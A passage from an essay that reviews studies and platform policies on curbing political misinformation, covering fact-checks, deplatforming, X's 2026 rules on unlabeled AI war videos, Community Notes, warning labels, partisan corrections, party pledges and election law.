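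It is unclear whether voters punish people who spread falsehoods. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies on abortion in which fact-checks improved people's accuracy and lowered their opinion of the politicians responsible. But *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments from the last two months of the 2020 American election in which fact-checks had minimal effects on political attitudes. Most voters had probably made up their minds about the candidates by then. If the penalty is usually that small, the letters worked because legislators feared it more than they needed to, and that fear could fade as they learned how small it is.

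### Correcting people who share politicians' claims

Many of the people who pass fakes on are followers repeating what a politician has said. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev ran an experiment on false claims that right-wing populist parties made before the 2019 European elections in France. Fact-checks cut the likelihood of sharing the claims by about 45 percent, whether people had to read the fact-check or could choose to. Beeder and Sørensen (2023) reproduced the result in *Replication Report*.

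Correcting people after they have shared something false may worsen what they share next. In *Perverse downstream consequences of debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues replied publicly to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, linking to fact-checks. The users then shared lower-quality, more partisan content. The researchers had suspected that a correction might make people defensive, or draw their attention from accuracy to how they looked to others.

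The two experiments differ in what they measured as well as in timing. One measured sharing of the claim itself, and the other measured what people posted next. Together they favour giving people the facts before they share over rebuking them in public afterwards. Platforms can add a note with the facts to the post, but only if someone has already checked the claim.

### Removing accounts

On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters broke into the US Capitol, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) tracked a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards. The number of panel members who shared QAnon conspiracy material fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

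The size of the effect is hard to establish. The riot, the arrests that followed and the change of president all happened in the same month, so some people would have posted less, or about other things, even without the removals. The accounts were also removed all at once, so the result can't show what removing one famous sharer would have done.

*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined the effect of the same removals on posts about vaccines. The researchers used earlier data to estimate what would have happened without the removals. Compared with that estimate, the odds of finding vaccine content from the community that included Trump's account fell by 86 percent, though part of the drop later reversed. They caution that the removals look successful if one looks only at that community.

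When an account is removed, others can take over. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, researchers simulated the spread of false stories about the 2020 election with particular accounts removed. Some repeat sharers had hundreds of thousands or millions of followers, but the researchers note that small accounts may share a story enough to keep it going without them. As with the radio host, removing a sharer prevents harm only if nobody else would have reached the same audience.

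*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* cites studies in which removed users moved to less regulated platforms, met more radical content there and became more polarised. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol* describes earlier findings as contradictory, but points to evidence that removals can reduce harm even when users go elsewhere. Both could be true, because removing a politician's account shrinks his audience, but the followers who go with him are probably those who trust him most.

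Removing an account also restricts political speech more severely than any other measure. Voters have good reason to want to see what an elected leader says, even when it is false, and a company that removes the leader's account decides for them whether they can. Removal makes more sense as a penalty for repeatedly sharing fakes than for sharing one picture, which may have been an honest mistake.

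### Pay and reach on platforms in 2026

Platforms have milder options, such as withholding money or showing a post to fewer people. In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, X said it would stop paying creators for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI, and permanently if they did it again. According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*, this was the platform's first rule requiring AI disclosure. Accounts could still post the videos, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) points out.

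X said it would find offenders through Community Notes and through data that AI tools leave in files. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found 11 posts with published notes about misleading AI material on the war. Those posts had more than 36 million views. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views, had proposed notes that X did not display because too few users had rated them. Penalising only the first group would cover about a fifth of the posts and 43 percent of the views. X might find others through the file data, but that data is easy to remove.

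A note is published only if people who have disagreed in the past agree on it. This protects politicians from a hostile crowd, but it leaves many accurate notes unseen. Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* cites a study that found more than 90 percent of notes were never published. It also quotes Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, who said a week after the announcement that the feeds he monitored were still full of AI-generated war content. One paying account posted a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, ignored a request from X's head of product to label it, and drew more than two million views.

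Pavithran reports in *New rules revealed* that X ended revenue sharing in September 2026 and replaced it with a programme for original posts. Applicants need at least five million views in three months, so the threat of losing pay now applies only to accounts with large audiences. Those are the right accounts to target if big sharers do most of the damage, but many of the most trusted sharers, such as a governor who reposts a fake photograph, don't depend on the money.

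Official accounts present a harder problem. A Tech Transparency Project report, cited by Daily Sabah, found more than two dozen paid X accounts belonging to Iranian officials and state media. Paid accounts get extra visibility, so X was selling reach to a government at war. X later removed the blue check marks from some of these accounts. For years, Meta kept its outside fact-checkers from rating politicians' own posts, on the grounds that voters should judge them. Such exemptions protect the accounts that the claim about trusted intermediaries is about.

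The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, has steadily criticized the company. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* (2026) describes a case about an AI-generated video of damaged buildings in Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. The account behind the video claimed to be a news outlet, but someone in the Philippines ran it. Meta refused to remove the video or label it "high risk", and the board overturned the decision on the label.

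In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board objects that Meta relies too much on users to disclose AI use and on staff to escalate individual cases. Some members also wanted Meta to show posts with the high-risk label to fewer people or stop recommending them. In September, Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the board wanted Meta to prioritize AI content when users report it.

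Demoting AI-generated posts so that only an account's followers see them could remove most of their views, because followers seem to have supplied only a minority of the views of such posts in the sample of misleading posts on X. It would do much less to reduce the credibility an account lends to a fake by sharing it, because followers are the people most likely to trust the account. A politician may also not know that a platform has demoted him, and so can't appeal. A platform that uses demotion should tell the account holder and publish the number of cases by party.

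YouTube also allows AI-generated videos but refuses to pay some of the people who make them, according to *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026). Such rules may reduce the amount of low-effort material, but low effort is a separate problem from deception.

### Warning the followers

If a trusted person won't stop sharing falsehoods, a platform can attach warnings to their posts. Twitter did this after the 2020 election, when Trump falsely claimed that fraud had cost him the presidency. For *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024), researchers showed 1,078 Americans four of these posts. A random half of the participants saw the posts with Twitter's "disputed" tag.

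Among the 290 Trump voters, the tags made no significant difference overall. But those who knew a lot about politics rated the claims as somewhat more truthful with the tag (d = 0.32), and so did those who had doubted that there was much fraud (d = 0.36). The second result is more worrying because a warning might have been expected to help these supporters. Biden voters disbelieved the claims with or without a tag. People who had voted for neither candidate believed the claims slightly less when they were tagged.

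The researchers urge caution about the backfire because the groups were small and the first result was no longer significant once they corrected for multiple comparisons. They are more confident that the tags didn't work on Trump voters than that the tags did harm. About one in ten participants also misremembered whether there had been a tag. Kreps, Kriner and Christenson (2020), in *When Twitter fact-checks Trump's tweets, it polarizes Americans even more*, had already reported that warnings on Trump's posts polarized people further.

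The word "disputed" may be part of the trouble, because it suggests that reasonable people disagree. An experiment by Clayton and colleagues found that tagging false headlines "rated false" reduced belief in them more than tagging them "disputed" did. Another, by Pennycook and colleagues, found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people rated false headlines without one as slightly more accurate, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. A platform that labels only a few fakes may therefore make the rest somewhat more believable.

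### Discrediting the source or correcting the claim

A warning can discredit the source of a claim instead of the claim itself. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 Americans fictional news articles. Most versions of each article contained a false claim. In one article, a researcher said that a blood-pressure drug also treated symptoms of the menopause. Some versions added that the claim was false, some that the researcher had concealed being funded by the drug's maker, and some added both. Participants then answered questions that measured, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they still relied on the claim.

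| Version of the article | Reliance on the false claim |
|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 |
| Source discredited | 5.17 |
| Claim corrected | 4.62 |
| Both | 4.17 |

Discrediting the source removed about three-fifths of the false claim's influence, correcting the claim removed about four-fifths, and doing both removed nearly all of it. The first figure may overstate the effect of discrediting the source, because every challenge also told readers to disregard the original information, which is itself a correction.

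A second experiment, with 564 people, compared individuals and media outlets as sources. Telling readers that the source had a record of false claims reduced reliance by 1.9 points when the source was a person and by 1.4 when it was an outlet. Pointing to a conflict of interest worked about equally well against both.

None of these sources had followers. Ecker and colleagues avoided political topics on purpose, and readers had no reason to defend an invented researcher. They cite a study by Wood and colleagues in which discrediting the sources of vaccine misinformation did not change what people believed, but correcting the claims did. A radio host's loyal listeners might take an attack on him as an attack on themselves. Politicians caught on authentic recordings could also abuse this tactic by attacking the journalists who published the recordings. Correcting the claim is the better first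 step, and a description of the source should stick to facts that readers can check.

### Corrections from one's own side

For people who trust a political party, it matters who issues a correction. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), researchers gave American adults information about a new vaccine. Some also read a false claim about it, and some of those then read a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders. The false claim made Democrats and Republicans think the vaccine was more harmful, to a similar degree. In both parties, the correction lowered that perception only when it was attributed to leaders of the reader's own party.

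Corrections from the other side may still have a small effect that the experiment missed. The result may also depend on the subject. The vaccine was new to participants, so they had little to go on except the name attached to the correction, as is often the case with breaking news. Party leaders also have to want to correct a fake, which is most likely when it embarrasses their own side and least likely when it hurts their opponents.

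The people best placed to correct a fake are therefore often the ones who shared it. Abbott, Paxton and Lawler all deleted the airman's picture, which stopped it spreading from their accounts but didn't let people who had already seen it know it was fake. If Abbott had posted that it was fake, the correction would have reached many of the same followers from someone they trusted. Platforms could encourage this by waiving a penalty for anyone who posts a correction within a day and leaves it up. Careless users could easily keep using the waiver, so it should probably lapse after two or three uses.

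### Pledges and legal duties

Parties can promise in advance not to share fakes, but the promise may not cover every election. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the European political parties signed a code of conduct promising not to spread deceptive content, including AI-generated fakes of candidates. The code did not cover the French national election a few weeks later, before which French parties published AI-generated images of crowds of migrants.

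Parties can also leave it to allies to spread fakes. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, raised the issue of creators with ties to a party in its comments on an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, which appeared during the 2026 election campaign. It also argued that Meta should label content whenever it poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, not only when the risk is particularly high. To cover creators with party ties, a pledge would need to bind anyone a party pays or supplies with material, not only official accounts. It would also need to name someone outside the parties to judge complaints.

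The law already applies to some people and outlets that share fakes. An American rule on broadcast hoaxes forbids a station to air false information about a crime or catastrophe if the station knows it is false, can foresee that airing it will cause substantial public harm, and does cause such harm. The host who shares the water-plant video would not break this rule, because he believes the video is real. Another American law bars stations from censoring candidates' own advertisements, so a station that checks every news picture carefully may still have to broadcast a candidate's fake.

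British election law covers more, making it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect the result, unless the publisher believed it on reasonable grounds. This test distinguishes a deceived sharer who checked from one who didn't, and the written record in step 7 of the newsroom procedure would help to show the difference. But a sharer could argue that a lifelike video was reasonable grounds, and that defence grows stronger as fakes improve. The offence is also limited to statements about candidates, so it doesn't cover a fake about a crowd or a reservoir.

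Full Fact (2026) wants the British government to add rules on deepfakes and political advertising to the Representation of the People Bill, and to give the Electoral Commission more powers. In its poll, 66 percent of British adults thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation. Only 9 percent trusted political parties to provide accurate information, and 86 percent distrusted them. People who distrust parties may welcome limits on what parties share, but are unlikely to want parties to set those limits.

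Any such rule will probably penalise one political side more than the other. In the sample from the 2024 American campaign, the accounts that spread AI images most widely leaned right more often than left. Even a fair rule would have penalised more accounts on the right, and those penalised would have had reason to suspect bias. Regulators and platforms can test for bias by having reviewers judge posts with names and party symbols hidden, then checking whether the penalties match those judgements. This would not settle every dispute, because someone still has to choose which posts to review.

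The greatest difficulty is that the people who most need restraining may control the rules. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, praised X's rule on war videos. According to Silverman and Mantzarlis, she had also helped restrict travel to the United States by five people who research disinformation or help to regulate platforms. Elon Musk, who reposted the cloned voice of Kamala Harris, owns X. Independent regulators and courts are safer judges than ministers or platform owners, but they are slow. A court that rules three months after an election can punish someone who shared a fake on the eve of the vote, but its ruling comes too late to affect how people voted.
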